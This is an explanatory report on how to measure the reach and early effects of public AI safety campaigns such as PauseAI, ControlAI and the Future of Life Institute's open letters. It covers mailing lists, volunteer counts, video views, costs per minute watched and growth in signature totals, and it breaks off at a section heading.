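# Measuring the reach and early effects of public AI safety campaigns

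## The campaigns and what there is to measure

Public campaigns on artificial intelligence (AI) safety ask people outside the AI industry to support slowing, pausing or prohibiting the development of the most advanced AI. Most date from 2023 or later, after OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the technology to a mass audience. Organisers gather signatures and email addresses, hold marches, brief lawmakers and talk to the press, hoping that governments and AI companies will change course. Figures on this activity are plentiful, but evidence of its effects is much scarcer. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the campaigns do not all ask for the same thing.

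### The main groups

The oldest is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), launched in May 2014. It funds research, lobbies on policy, makes films and organises open letters. FLI's *Our history* dates the institute's pause letter to March 2023, a couple of weeks after OpenAI released the model GPT-4. The letter called for a pause on training any larger model. In this debate, a pause means a halt to developing more powerful AI systems until stated conditions are met. Proposals differ on which systems and which conditions.

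The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit founded in 2022, published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes its purpose as promoting policies that maintain US leadership in AI and protect against national security threats, which is very different from demanding that AI development stop.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. FLI's letter inspired the group's name, and FLI is now its largest single funder (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*), so FLI and PauseAI are not wholly independent signs of public demand. PauseAI wants a global pause and mainly organises protests and trains volunteers to lobby. It is a federation of national chapters, including PauseAI UK, led by Joseph Miller. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the British chapter's work, describes PauseAI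 US, led by Holly Elmore, as a separate organisation that works with the others only informally. A figure for "PauseAI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which organisation it covers.

ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, was already campaigning around the British government's AI summit in 2023. It wants a global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. Its staff brief lawmakers one by one, and its website helps citizens write to their representatives.

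Stop the AI Race, whose organisers include the filmmaker and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, marched in San Francisco in March 2026. On its event page, the group demanded that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a conditional global pause. It is separate from Stop AI, which two former PauseAI activists started in 2024 after Elmore expelled them for favouring illegal civil disobedience. Because the names are so similar, a count of press mentions could confuse the two groups.

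Pull the Plug began in Britain in late 2025. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. It organises marches and a universities campaign, and it wants citizens' assemblies (panels of ordinary people advised by experts) to make binding decisions about AI. Pull The Plug's *About Us* objects to "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI", and the group denies being against AI itself.

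Irreplaceable is the newest campaign. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched it in the United States in August 2026, as KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported. It demands federal legislation and a freeze on AI development, and its main action so far has been a national walkout in October 2026.

### Extinction risk, present harms and mixed crowds

FLI, CAIS, PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop the AI Race focus on the risks of future AI systems, up to and including human extinction. Pull the Plug focuses on harms people already report: surveillance, misinformation, the copying of artists' work and the spread of data centres. Irreplaceable deliberately combines the two. It lists its aims as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and only the slowdown concerns existential risk.

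The distinction is less clear in practice than in the mission statements. FLI and ControlAI have both campaigned against deepfakes, and PauseAI UK sees concern about job losses and autonomous weapons as a step towards concern about extinction. Joint events bring together people with different concerns. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug held a march together in London in February 2026, and PauseAI UK says the two groups turned out in equal numbers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports meeting picture-book illustrators angry about the scraping of their work, people worried about water use, and a computing graduate who feared extinction. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) relays the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants in a Stop the AI Race protest came from AI safety circles and half from groups opposed to data centres.

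AI campaigns have different aims, which matters for any headcount. At Irreplaceable's walkout, protesters outside OpenAI's office held signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". ControlAI, by contrast, refuses to support moratoriums on data centres because they do not address extinction risk. A person may therefore march against a data centre, be described in the press as an opponent of advanced AI, and be counted as a supporter of a ban on superintelligence without having formed any opinion about one.

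### From message to policy

Most campaigns rely on a similar series of steps. A person sees or hears the message, remembers it, changes a view and acts, and then a lawmaker or company responds. Each step has its own measures.

| Link | What one can measure | What a large number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person meets the message | Number of different people who saw it; views and list sizes are rough stand-ins | Whether anyone took it in |
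| The person remembers it | Survey questions about recall, days or weeks later | Whether they agreed |
| The person changes a view | The same poll question, asked in the same way on several dates; randomised experiments | Whether they care enough to do anything |
| The person acts | Signatures, letters, donations, attendance at marches | Whether anyone in power noticed |
| A lawmaker or company responds | Public statements, amendments, votes, changes in company practice | Whether it would have happened anyway |

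People drop out at every link, usually in unknown proportions, so a large number at one link doesn't imply a large number at the next. A video with a million views may have changed no minds. The hundred thousand people who signed a petition may all have held that opinion before the campaign began, in which case the signatures are evidence of action but not of a change of view.

ControlAI's British work illustrates the losses. In 2026, lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI had a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. These roughly 50,000 British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author estimate that the emails alone brought in some 5 to 10 of the 125 parliamentarians who had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Most of the signatures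 came from staff approaching lawmakers cold, briefing them and asking them to sign. The mailing list therefore accounts for little of the growth in signatures, although the two grew together.

One comparison case is Greenpeace's drive to recruit "climate voters" before the British general election of 2024. It collected 223,737 pledges, but candidates received only 10,315 emails, about one for every 22 pledges. A pledge is given a low rating because it takes almost no effort to sign.

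Not every group tries to move people along the whole chain. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that persuading more of the public is not the chapter's strength. The organisers expect progress in AI to alarm people, and they see their own job as turning that alarm into protests and meetings with lawmakers. It would be unfair to judge them by whether national opinion shifted. But if advances in AI drive recruitment, a growing membership is weak evidence that the organising works.

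### Reach, output and effect in a small example

Suppose a group in one town builds a web form for writing to the local councillor about AI, and pays for an advertisement. The advertisement appears on screens 60 times, but only 20 different people see it. The group's reach is the number of different people who come across its message, in this case 20. Five of those people send a letter through the form. The letters are an output, meaning something a campaign does or collects. The conversion rate from seeing the advertisement to writing is 5 in 20, or 25%.

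However, two of the five were already worried and would have written without the form. Those two letters are the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the campaign. The campaign's effect is the number of letters actually sent minus the counterfactual, or 5 − 2 = 3 letters.

The following month an AI system at the local hospital fails and the story leads the news. This is a news shock, a sudden event that draws public attention to AI. Now twelve people use the form, nine of whom would have written anyway. The output has more than doubled, but the effect is still 12 − 9 = 3 letters. The organiser cannot know that nine would have written anyway, so she subtracts the two letters that would arrive in an ordinary month and reports an effect of ten.

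The mistake can also run the other way. If frightened people rarely know whom to write to, perhaps only four of the twelve would have written unaided. The form's effect would then be eight letters, far more than in the month before the failure. The output is twelve letters in both versions, but the effect depends on how many people would have written without the form, which can only be estimated. These figures cover only letters, and the effect on the councillor's vote could still be zero.

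### Who wants the figures and who supplies them

Organisers need measures to decide where to put their volunteers and money, and donors need them to choose between groups. Much of the published evidence is addressed to donors. *One year of PauseAI UK* includes an appeal for money, published when the chapter, which cost about £100,000 a year, had funding only until the end of June 2026. The comparison by lgonza and a co-author ends with a case for giving ControlAI more money. They think that, for people worried about extinction, few other uses of a donation would probably achieve as much per pound as ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers. Both belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, took their data from its impact report, website and staff, and let it comment on the draft. They disclosed all this and invited criticism. Outsiders can check the names on a public statement, but not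 the size of a mailing list, let alone an estimate of how many lawmakers signed because of an email.

Claims that a campaign had an effect need more care than counts. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* lists among its achievements that the British prime minister gave a speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk. He did give the speech, but a list of achievements does not address whether he would have given it without the campaign.

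Journalists often get their figures from the organiser, so a figure or superlative in the press is not always an independent observation. For example, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) repeats PauseAI's own description of its November 2026 rally as the group's largest to date.

Opponents of the campaigns also measure them, and they have their own incentives. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, put the word "protests" in inverted commas, and small crowds and wealthy funders are useful facts for an argument that the panic is manufactured. Other critics think the campaigns have too much influence of the wrong kind. After an attempted firebombing of the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can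 radicalise anxious young followers. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said that none contained an explicit call to violence and that he was never a member. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of the groups. As with other claims about the campaigns' effects, testing Weiss-Blatt's argument requires an estimate of what would have happened without the campaigns, including what the suspect would have done.

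### Campaign and news events, November 2022 to December 2026

Campaign events and news shocks often fall in the same week. In September 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) discusses alongside a similar effort in Britain. Within the same two weeks, a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote about the dangers, and campaigners demonstrated in London and San Francisco. A comparison of August with October would measure the combined effect of all these events.

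- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, and FLI publishes its letter calling for a pause.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI, and CAIS publishes its statement on extinction risk.
- November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
- December 2024: ControlAI begins approaching British parliamentarians.
- June 2025: PauseAI holds its first conference, in London.
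- August 2025: PauseAI UK publishes an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind.
- September 2025: Activists begin hunger strikes outside Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London.
- October 2025: FLI publishes a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- December 2025: British MPs debate AI safety in Westminster Hall.
- January 2026: The House of Lords holds two debates on superintelligence.
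- 28 February 2026: PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug march through King's Cross, London.
- 18 March 2026: British MPs table an amendment on emergency powers to shut down AI systems.
- 21 March 2026: Stop the AI Race marches between AI companies' offices in San Francisco.
- 10 April 2026: An attacker tries to firebomb Altman's home.
- August 2026: Irreplaceable launches.
- 3 September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce their bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.
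- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, who has resigned from Anthropic, publicly accuses AI companies of gambling with people's lives.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower improvement of AI models.
- 15 September 2026: PauseAI UK protests at Downing Street, as Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported.
- 17 September 2026: Stop the AI Race rallies outside a software conference in San Francisco, an event that Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, covered.
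- 20 October 2026: Irreplaceable leads its national walkout in the United States.
- 21 November 2026: PauseAI holds a rally for a moratorium on advanced AI.
- 5 December 2026: Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion hold the March Against the Machines in London.

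## Counting subscribers, members, volunteers and viewers

PauseAI counts more than 2,000 members on its chat server, according to an undated page about its achievements, and ControlAI has more than 200,000 addresses on its mailing list. These figures do not show that ControlAI has a hundred times as many supporters, because joining a chat server is different from joining a mailing list, and neither requires any activity after the first day. Counts of volunteers and video views have other problems. A better figure exists for each of these measures, but the groups seldom publish it.

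### Mailing lists

The size of a mailing list is the number of people who gave an email address and have not unsubscribed. Many people who abandon their accounts or stop opening messages never unsubscribe, so a list can keep growing while its readership shrinks.

How people joined a list also matters. Visitors to one petition page, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), can sign a declaration. The campaigning organisation Ekō then sends signers updates about "this and similar campaigns" until they opt out, so people can end up on its mailing list just by signing the declaration. The page's sharing link contains tags that identify the campaign and the medium. With tags like these, a group can usually separate the addresses it gained through advertising from those that came through friends or news stories, and it could publish the split. Advertising can bring in committed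 people, but a list that grows through advertising may reflect a larger budget more than wider public concern.

A better figure is the number of subscribers who did something in the last 90 days, such as clicking a link, writing to a lawmaker or coming to an event. Opened emails are a poor substitute because some mail programs load messages automatically. Another useful figure is retention, the share of people joining in a given month who are still active six months later.

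The closest thing to an activity figure for ControlAI comes from its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), who reported that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used the group's tools to contact lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. That is about 15% of the 200,000 on the list. The comparison is rough because the list figure dates from some months later, fourteen months is a long period over which to count activity, and people can use the tools without subscribing. Miotti's figure is still much firmer than the claim on the group's home page, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, that it informs "millions of people". The page gives no count to support this claim, and only something like video views could produce a number that large.

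All these figures predate the surge in sign-ups that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026.

### An example: 10,000 emails from British subscribers

ControlAI's roughly 50,000 British subscribers sent 10,000 emails, which lgonza and a co-author credit with 5 to 10 parliamentary signatures. That is 0.2 emails per subscriber, but keen subscribers write more than once, so fewer than one in five may have written. Miotti's totals for Britain and the United States are 160,000 messages from 30,000 people, or about 5.3 each. At that rate, about 1,900 people would have sent the British emails, less than 4% of the list. The rate is probably too high for Britain, because Americans can write to two senators and a representative, while Britons have only one MP. The share of British subscribers who wrote could be anywhere from a few per cent to about 20%.

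The totals are also hard to reconcile. If British subscribers sent only about 10,000 of the 160,000 messages, they made up a quarter of the list but sent about 6% of the messages. Americans writing to several lawmakers at once might explain much of the difference, or the figures from the two sources might measure different things. A breakdown by country, with people and messages counted separately, would show why.

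The figure of 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature depends on the assumptions that these 5 to 10 lawmakers would not have signed without the emails, and that the emails contributed nothing to the remaining signatures, most of which followed briefings by staff. It is therefore not a reliable guide to how many more emails would produce another signature.

Either assumption could be wrong. Suppose ten lawmakers signed after receiving emails, but four of them would have signed anyway. Each signature gained through the emails then took 10,000 ÷ 6, or about 1,700 emails. Suppose instead that all ten signed because of the emails, and that emails also persuaded 20 others to accept a briefing, after which they signed. The emails then contributed to 30 signatures, at about 330 emails each. ControlAI leans towards the more generous reading, telling visitors to its home page that lawmakers support the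 campaign partly because they have received "thousands of messages from people like you". lgonza and the co-author estimate that emails alone produced 4% to 8% of the 125 signatures.

One could learn more by looking at lawmakers whom ControlAI approached in the same month and comparing those who had already heard from constituents with those who had not. This would still not be decisive, because places with many worried constituents may also elect sympathetic MPs.

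If 10,000 emails were spread evenly over the 650 members of the House of Commons, each MP would receive about 15 over the whole campaign. An organiser also can't use this average to predict the effect of the next thousand emails, because an MP might ignore 15 emails that arrive over a year but notice 15 that arrive in a week.

### Members

"Member" can mean someone who pays a subscription, has registered, or has an account in a chat group. Paid membership is the strictest definition because it lapses unless the person renews it.

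PauseAI's figure of more than 2,000 is a count of accounts on its Discord chat server. Joining is easy, and an account stays in the total until its owner leaves or a moderator removes it. PauseAI's statement about the suspect in the Altman attack showed that it does not regard everyone on the server as a member, so its membership must be smaller than the number of accounts, but how much smaller is unclear. The number of accounts that had posted or signed up for an event in the last 90 days would be more informative.

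Retention is just as hard to establish. PauseAI UK says that its social events help keep people active "for months and years", which is plausible, but it gives no retention rate. PauseAI US told donors that a fundraiser brought in $100,000, more than a third of what the group needed for 2025. This implies a budget of somewhat under $300,000 for the year but doesn't show how many members the group has.

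### Volunteers

A volunteer might run a local chapter or might once have handed out leaflets, so a headcount means little without the hours each person gives. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK was unusually specific when a commenter asked how many dedicated volunteers the chapter had. He wrote that about 20 people spend more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 turn up fairly reliably to events or activities when prompted.

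The 20 core volunteers together contribute at least 60 hours a month, less than half of one full-time job, although some may give far more than the minimum. PauseAI's global page lists "100+ volunteers", about the same as Miller's looser figure for Britain alone. The global figure is either old or based on a stricter definition, so adding or comparing the two would be a mistake.

Definitions can also shift between a baseline and a target. PauseAI UK hopes eventually to have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, and Miller would count anyone who gives five hours a month, including time at events. His baseline figure of 20 excludes time at events. Some of the 100 regular participants may already meet the target's definition, so a chart running from 20 to 10,000 would exaggerate the growth.

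Stipends can increase the hours volunteers work without increasing the number of volunteers. PauseAI sought €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026, arguing that a stipend allows someone with a few spare hours at weekends to lead a chapter. If this works, the same volunteers will do much more, and total hours per month would show the increase. The number still volunteering six months after a stipend ended would show how far the increase depended on the money.

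### Video views

Each platform sets its own definition of a view. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time a Short (a brief vertical video) starts or replays, with no minimum viewing time. View counts on any platform can overstate the number of people reached, because one person may watch the same video several times.

Even genuine views may be brief. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and organises protests, posted figures for his most popular TikTok clip in a discussion of Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025). The clip had 1.4 million views, and TikTok reported that 15.5% of viewers, or about 217,000, watched all of it. About 11,000 people went on to follow his account.

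Paid promotion makes the numbers even harder to interpret. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn a total of just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The paid videos show how large an audience ControlAI could pay to reach, but most of those viewers presumably came for the host, so only the channel's 8,000 views are evidence of how many people sought ControlAI out.

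Adding up subscribers is an even weaker measure of reach. Miotti's report mentions 14 videos made with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge page whose signatures the Center for AI Safety will deliver to lawmakers, advertises creators with "300M+ subscribers". Such totals count someone who follows five of the creators five times, and many subscribers will never see the relevant video. Subscriber numbers can also understate an audience. Drew Spartz, whose channel has about 300,000 subscribers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that one of his videos reached 10 million views. It had flopped until he replaced the word "blackmail" in the title with "murder". A rise in views after a title change is better evidence of the title's appeal than of public interest in the argument.

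Minutes watched are a better measure than views, preferably with the number of unique viewers and the paid share stated separately. When a creator does not disclose promotion, Trazzi suggests comparing likes with views. A video with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, and he estimates that the ratio would be 20 to 40 times higher if nobody had paid to promote the video.

The table gives the latest figures from before September 2026 and what is missing beside each.

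| Organisation | Figure, date and source | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, mailing list | Over 200,000 addresses, May 2026 (lgonza) | Subscribers active in the last 90 days; share gained through advertising |
| ControlAI, people acting | Over 30,000 contacted lawmakers, December 2024 to January 2026 (Miotti) | Breakdown by country; how many acted more than once |
| PauseAI, global | Over 2,000 chat accounts and 100 volunteers, undated (PauseAI) | Active accounts; hours; newsletter subscribers |
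| PauseAI UK | About 20 regular volunteers and perhaps 100 participants, first half of 2026 (PauseAI UK) | Mailing list; retention |
| PauseAI US | $100,000 raised towards 2025 (PauseAI US) | Members, volunteers and mailing list |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 video and media projects funded by April 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | Minutes watched; number of different viewers |

Nearly every figure comes from the organisation it describes. Groups also wrote most of their own entries in a wider survey of the field by Gates (2026), *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, and nobody checked those entries independently.

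### Budgets and the cost of a subscriber

These groups spend little by the standards of national campaigns. PauseAI's global organisation has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, and PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time staff over 2025 and early 2026, about three of them working on the British Parliament, which suggests a considerably larger budget than either PauseAI organisation has. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on creators alone, which would exceed the global PauseAI organisation's three-year total in about six months.

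Cost per subscriber is the money spent on recruitment divided by the number of people who join. Suppose a group spends $10,000 on advertisements and gains 5,000 addresses, at $2 each. If only 1,000 of those people are still active six months later, the group has spent $10 per active subscriber. A second group that pays $4 per address but keeps half of its recruits over the same period spends less per active subscriber, $8, despite paying twice as much per address.

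Free advertising makes the cost per subscriber harder to calculate. PauseAI lists among its achievements a Google grant worth $10,000 of advertisements a month. Counting only cash spending would treat every subscriber gained through these advertisements as free, which would badly mislead another group that had to pay for its own. Staff time raises the same difficulty. The accounts by Miotti and lgonza give neither the recruitment spending for ControlAI's list nor its number of active subscribers, so any cost per subscriber would be guesswork.

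### The cost of a minute watched

Videos are better documented. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen wanted to evaluate AI safety work as GiveWell evaluates global health charities, and they began with YouTube because the data were easiest to get. For each channel, they multiplied the views of every video by its length and by 33%, their estimate of how much of a video the average viewer watches. They used real viewing data instead when creators supplied them. They then divided the minutes watched by the cost, counting unpaid work at a market salary and subtracting income from advertisements and sponsors.

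Robert Miles, one of the earliest YouTubers on AI safety, had about 31.6 million viewer minutes by this method. Abramovitch and Chen estimate his costs at $1 million over ten years, extrapolating from about $300,000 in known grants over three years. That gives about 32 viewer minutes per dollar.

They then multiplied the minutes by three weights:

- Audience starts at 1 for a person drawn at random from the world's population and rises for viewers with more influence or resources.
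- Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, with Miles's average video set at 1.
- Alignment runs from −1 to 1 according to how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear.

With these weights, good channels delivered 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. The two evaluators calculated that a dollar would buy about 10 minutes by paying people the average world wage to watch, about 8 through YouTube promotion, and about 8 through a Super Bowl advertisement (24 with a higher weight for American viewers). Most of these comparison figures are in raw minutes and exclude the cost of making the video, so they are not directly comparable with the channel figures. Miles's combined weight of 12 turns 32 raw minutes per dollar into about 380 adjusted minutes. His channel therefore delivers four times as many minutes per dollar as YouTube promotion before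 his minutes are weighted, and nearly fifty times as many after.

Mox, a venue in San Francisco, promoted a paid fellowship for twenty video creators with an estimate of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, which it described as "two hours of attention per dollar". Playing time is an upper limit on attention, because a video can run while its viewer does something else. The estimate is also an average over past work. Abramovitch and Chen acknowledged that a donor should ask what the next dollar would buy, which could be much less once the most talented creators have funding.

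Several of their inputs turned out to be wrong. They had estimated that Rational Animations, an animated channel, cost about $3.5 million, but the channel then reported costs of nearly $4.4 million. Trazzi said they had understated his TikTok viewing time by a factor of ten, and that the correct figure was 160 minutes per dollar, not 18. He also thought 33% was far too high an estimate of how much of a podcast viewers watch, since viewers of his own most popular ones watched 12% on average. Real viewing data from the creators would correct errors of this kind.

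The dispute over weights is harder to resolve. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, while Trazzi, who was judging his own work, arrived at 2.7. Abramovitch based Miles's high audience weight partly on conversations with about 50 people. He met nearly all of them at Mox or at a social evening, and he conceded that this tilted the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety circles. He defended the weight by arguing that Miles reaches young people interested in science who might become safety researchers.

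That weight is sensible for a recruiter but poorly suited to a public campaign. A campaign for a pause needs voters, and a retired bus driver's vote counts as much as a computer scientist's. The alignment weight can also reverse a ranking. In the evaluators' illustration, someone who most wants viewers to pursue AI safety careers gives a video advocating a pause a weight of 0.5, while PauseAI would presumably give it 1. Abramovitch and Chen invited readers to substitute their own weights, so anyone who quotes their adjusted figures should say whose weights they reflect, and raw minutes are safer for comparing campaigns.

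Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) argues mainly that minutes are the wrong thing to count. A viewer's hundredth minute probably matters less than the first, and the same people tend to follow all the AI safety channels, so totalling minutes across channels overstates how many people they reach. Abramovitch replied that longer videos are more likely to lead to action. Trazzi proposed measuring the action directly. A Siliconversations video devoted entirely to persuading viewers to email their representatives through ControlAI's tool led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views and, as Trazzi understood from people at both organisations, produced many fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been a rate of only 0.14%.

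The difference between the channels is large enough that it would hold even if the counts were quite inaccurate, though the number of emails may not match the number of people, and the smaller channel's viewers may already have been worried. Counting emails also favours videos that ask for something quick. Trazzi accepted that a film that starts someone on a career change might show no result for years, and such a film would score zero on a count of emails sent in the following week.

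## Counting signatures and pledges

Signing a statement takes even less effort than emailing a lawmaker. Campaigns use signatures as evidence that eminent people agree with them, that many people do, or both. A few dozen genuine names can establish the first claim, but the second depends more on an accurate total than on who signed. Organisers often display famous names and a running total on the same page, though a list can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for the other.

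### Four statements and their signers

FLI organised three of the best-known public statements on advanced AI, and CAIS organised the statement on extinction risk.

| Statement | What signers endorse | Who signs | Identity checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Invited people, then anyone | Tightened after false signatures appeared | 31,810 in August 2026 |
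| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Experts and public figures | Email confirmation or personal contact | Over 350 at launch |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Invited people, then anyone | Email confirmation, filters and staff review | 134,015 in February 2026 |
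| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | A long list of principles, from child safety to legal liability | Organisations and individuals | Unclear; some endorsers appear twice | Hidden |

Wording strongly affects who signs. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made a specific demand of AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman did not sign it. He complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, a single 22-word sentence that does not ask for a pause. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signers. The only launch total, more than 350 signers, comes from a minor website, DigitalRosh's *Statement on AI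 Risk*. The milder text probably explains the new signers better than any change of mind between March and May.

The 2025 statement is almost as short, but it calls for a prohibition. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, FLI's newsletter of 1 November 2025, named two AI company executives who had signed, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang. It did not name the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

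Signers can also disagree about what a short text means. FLI's headline described the statement as a ban, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, wrote that "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The total counts only people who accepted one sentence, and some of them might reject any particular law based on it.

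The Pro-Human AI Declaration covers several issues, so a signature doesn't show which of them mattered most to the signer. Hardin (2026) announced it in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* as a set of principles shared by conservatives and progressives. Its endorsers include teachers' and actors' unions, evangelical leaders, parents' groups, ControlAI and PauseAI. Another endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, added that some provisions on liability and competition would need further work. A parents' group may have signed mainly because of the principles on children, so its signature is weak evidence that its members want superintelligence prohibited.

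### What famous names are evidence of

Sceptics can object that a list of famous signers mostly reflects whom the organisers know, and the objection has some merit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI's staff wrote the 2023 letter in consultation with a few experts, and the other signers learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. Organisers also rarely publish how many people declined, so readers usually can't tell whether fifty signatures came from 60 invitations or 5,000.

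Adding the signatories of the 2025 statement to those of the 2026 declaration also counts some people twice. Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Glenn Beck and Richard Branson all signed both. Their second signatures suggest that they had not changed their minds.

The usual reply is that the signers are too varied for the organizers' contacts to be the whole explanation. Bannon was Donald Trump's chief strategist and Rice was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and each has an audience that might dislike seeing the two names together. CAIS argued in its newsletter that the breadth of the 2025 list shows opinions changing. The list does refute the claim that only one party, or only people outside AI research, worries about superintelligence, because a few genuine counterexamples are enough. It is much weaker evidence that opinions are changing, since the earlier letters had different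 texts and went to different people. It also can't establish what share of conservatives or scientists agree, which would take a survey of a random sample from a defined group, such as everyone who presented work at a particular conference.

A signature is stronger evidence of conviction when the signer has something to lose. The Future of Life Institute reported in a 2026 newsletter that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for an option to slow down. An employee who publicly signs such a request may risk their career, while a retired politician usually risks much less.

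### How the 2025 total grew

Published signature counts for the Statement on Superintelligence varied widely on its first day, 22 October 2025. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported more than 800 signers at the announcement, and The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000. By that evening FLI advertised more than 15,000. These figures need not conflict, because organisers usually collect the first names privately and then open the form to everyone. FLI's list of open letters dates the statement to 22 September, which may be when it began asking people to sign.

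The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded 32,214 signatures soon afterwards in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and CAIS reported more than 50,000 before the end of the month. The later totals come from the Future of Life Institute's newsletters, including *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), and from saved copies of its list of letters.

| Period | Total at the end | Average added per day |
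|---|---|---|
| 22 October to 1 November 2025 | Almost 65,000 | About 6,500 |
| 1 November to 1 December 2025 | Over 120,000 | About 1,800 |
| 1 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 | 134,015 | Under 200 |
| 12 February to August 2026 | 134,015 | None shown |

Nearly half of the signatures arrived in the first ten days and about 90% within forty. Launches tend to produce this pattern because news coverage, signers' own posts and the organiser's newsletter all reach people in the same week. Many of them already agree and only need someone to ask. Later signers must come from people who missed the launch or were unsure, and the organisers have less news to offer them. The steep early growth therefore mainly reflects how quickly the request reached existing sympathisers. Projecting the growth from 15,000 to 65,000 forward at the same rate would have given a forecast of more than five million signatures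 by 1 December.

November's total is still higher than expected from a simple burst of signatures at launch. A popular video may have sent people to the form, or FLI may have added a batch of signatures from a partner. Daily totals, split by how each person reached the form, would show why.

The 2023 letter appeared to grow more slowly at first. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signers on 29 March, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 two days later, about 6% of the eventual total. However, FLI had just tightened its checks. When staff review signatures before publishing them, slow growth in the published count may reflect a backlog rather than a lack of interest.

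Signature totals, like mailing lists, include people who have lost interest, and a signer who changes their mind has to contact the organiser to withdraw. A total usually falls only when an organiser removes false or duplicate entries, which may have happened with the 2023 letter. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* preserves a copy of the letter's page from 23 February 2026 with 33,705 signatures, but by August the page showed 31,810. Another FLI page already showed the lower figure on 12 February, so the two pages may not have been in sync.

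### Why FLI published both 71,390 and 134,015

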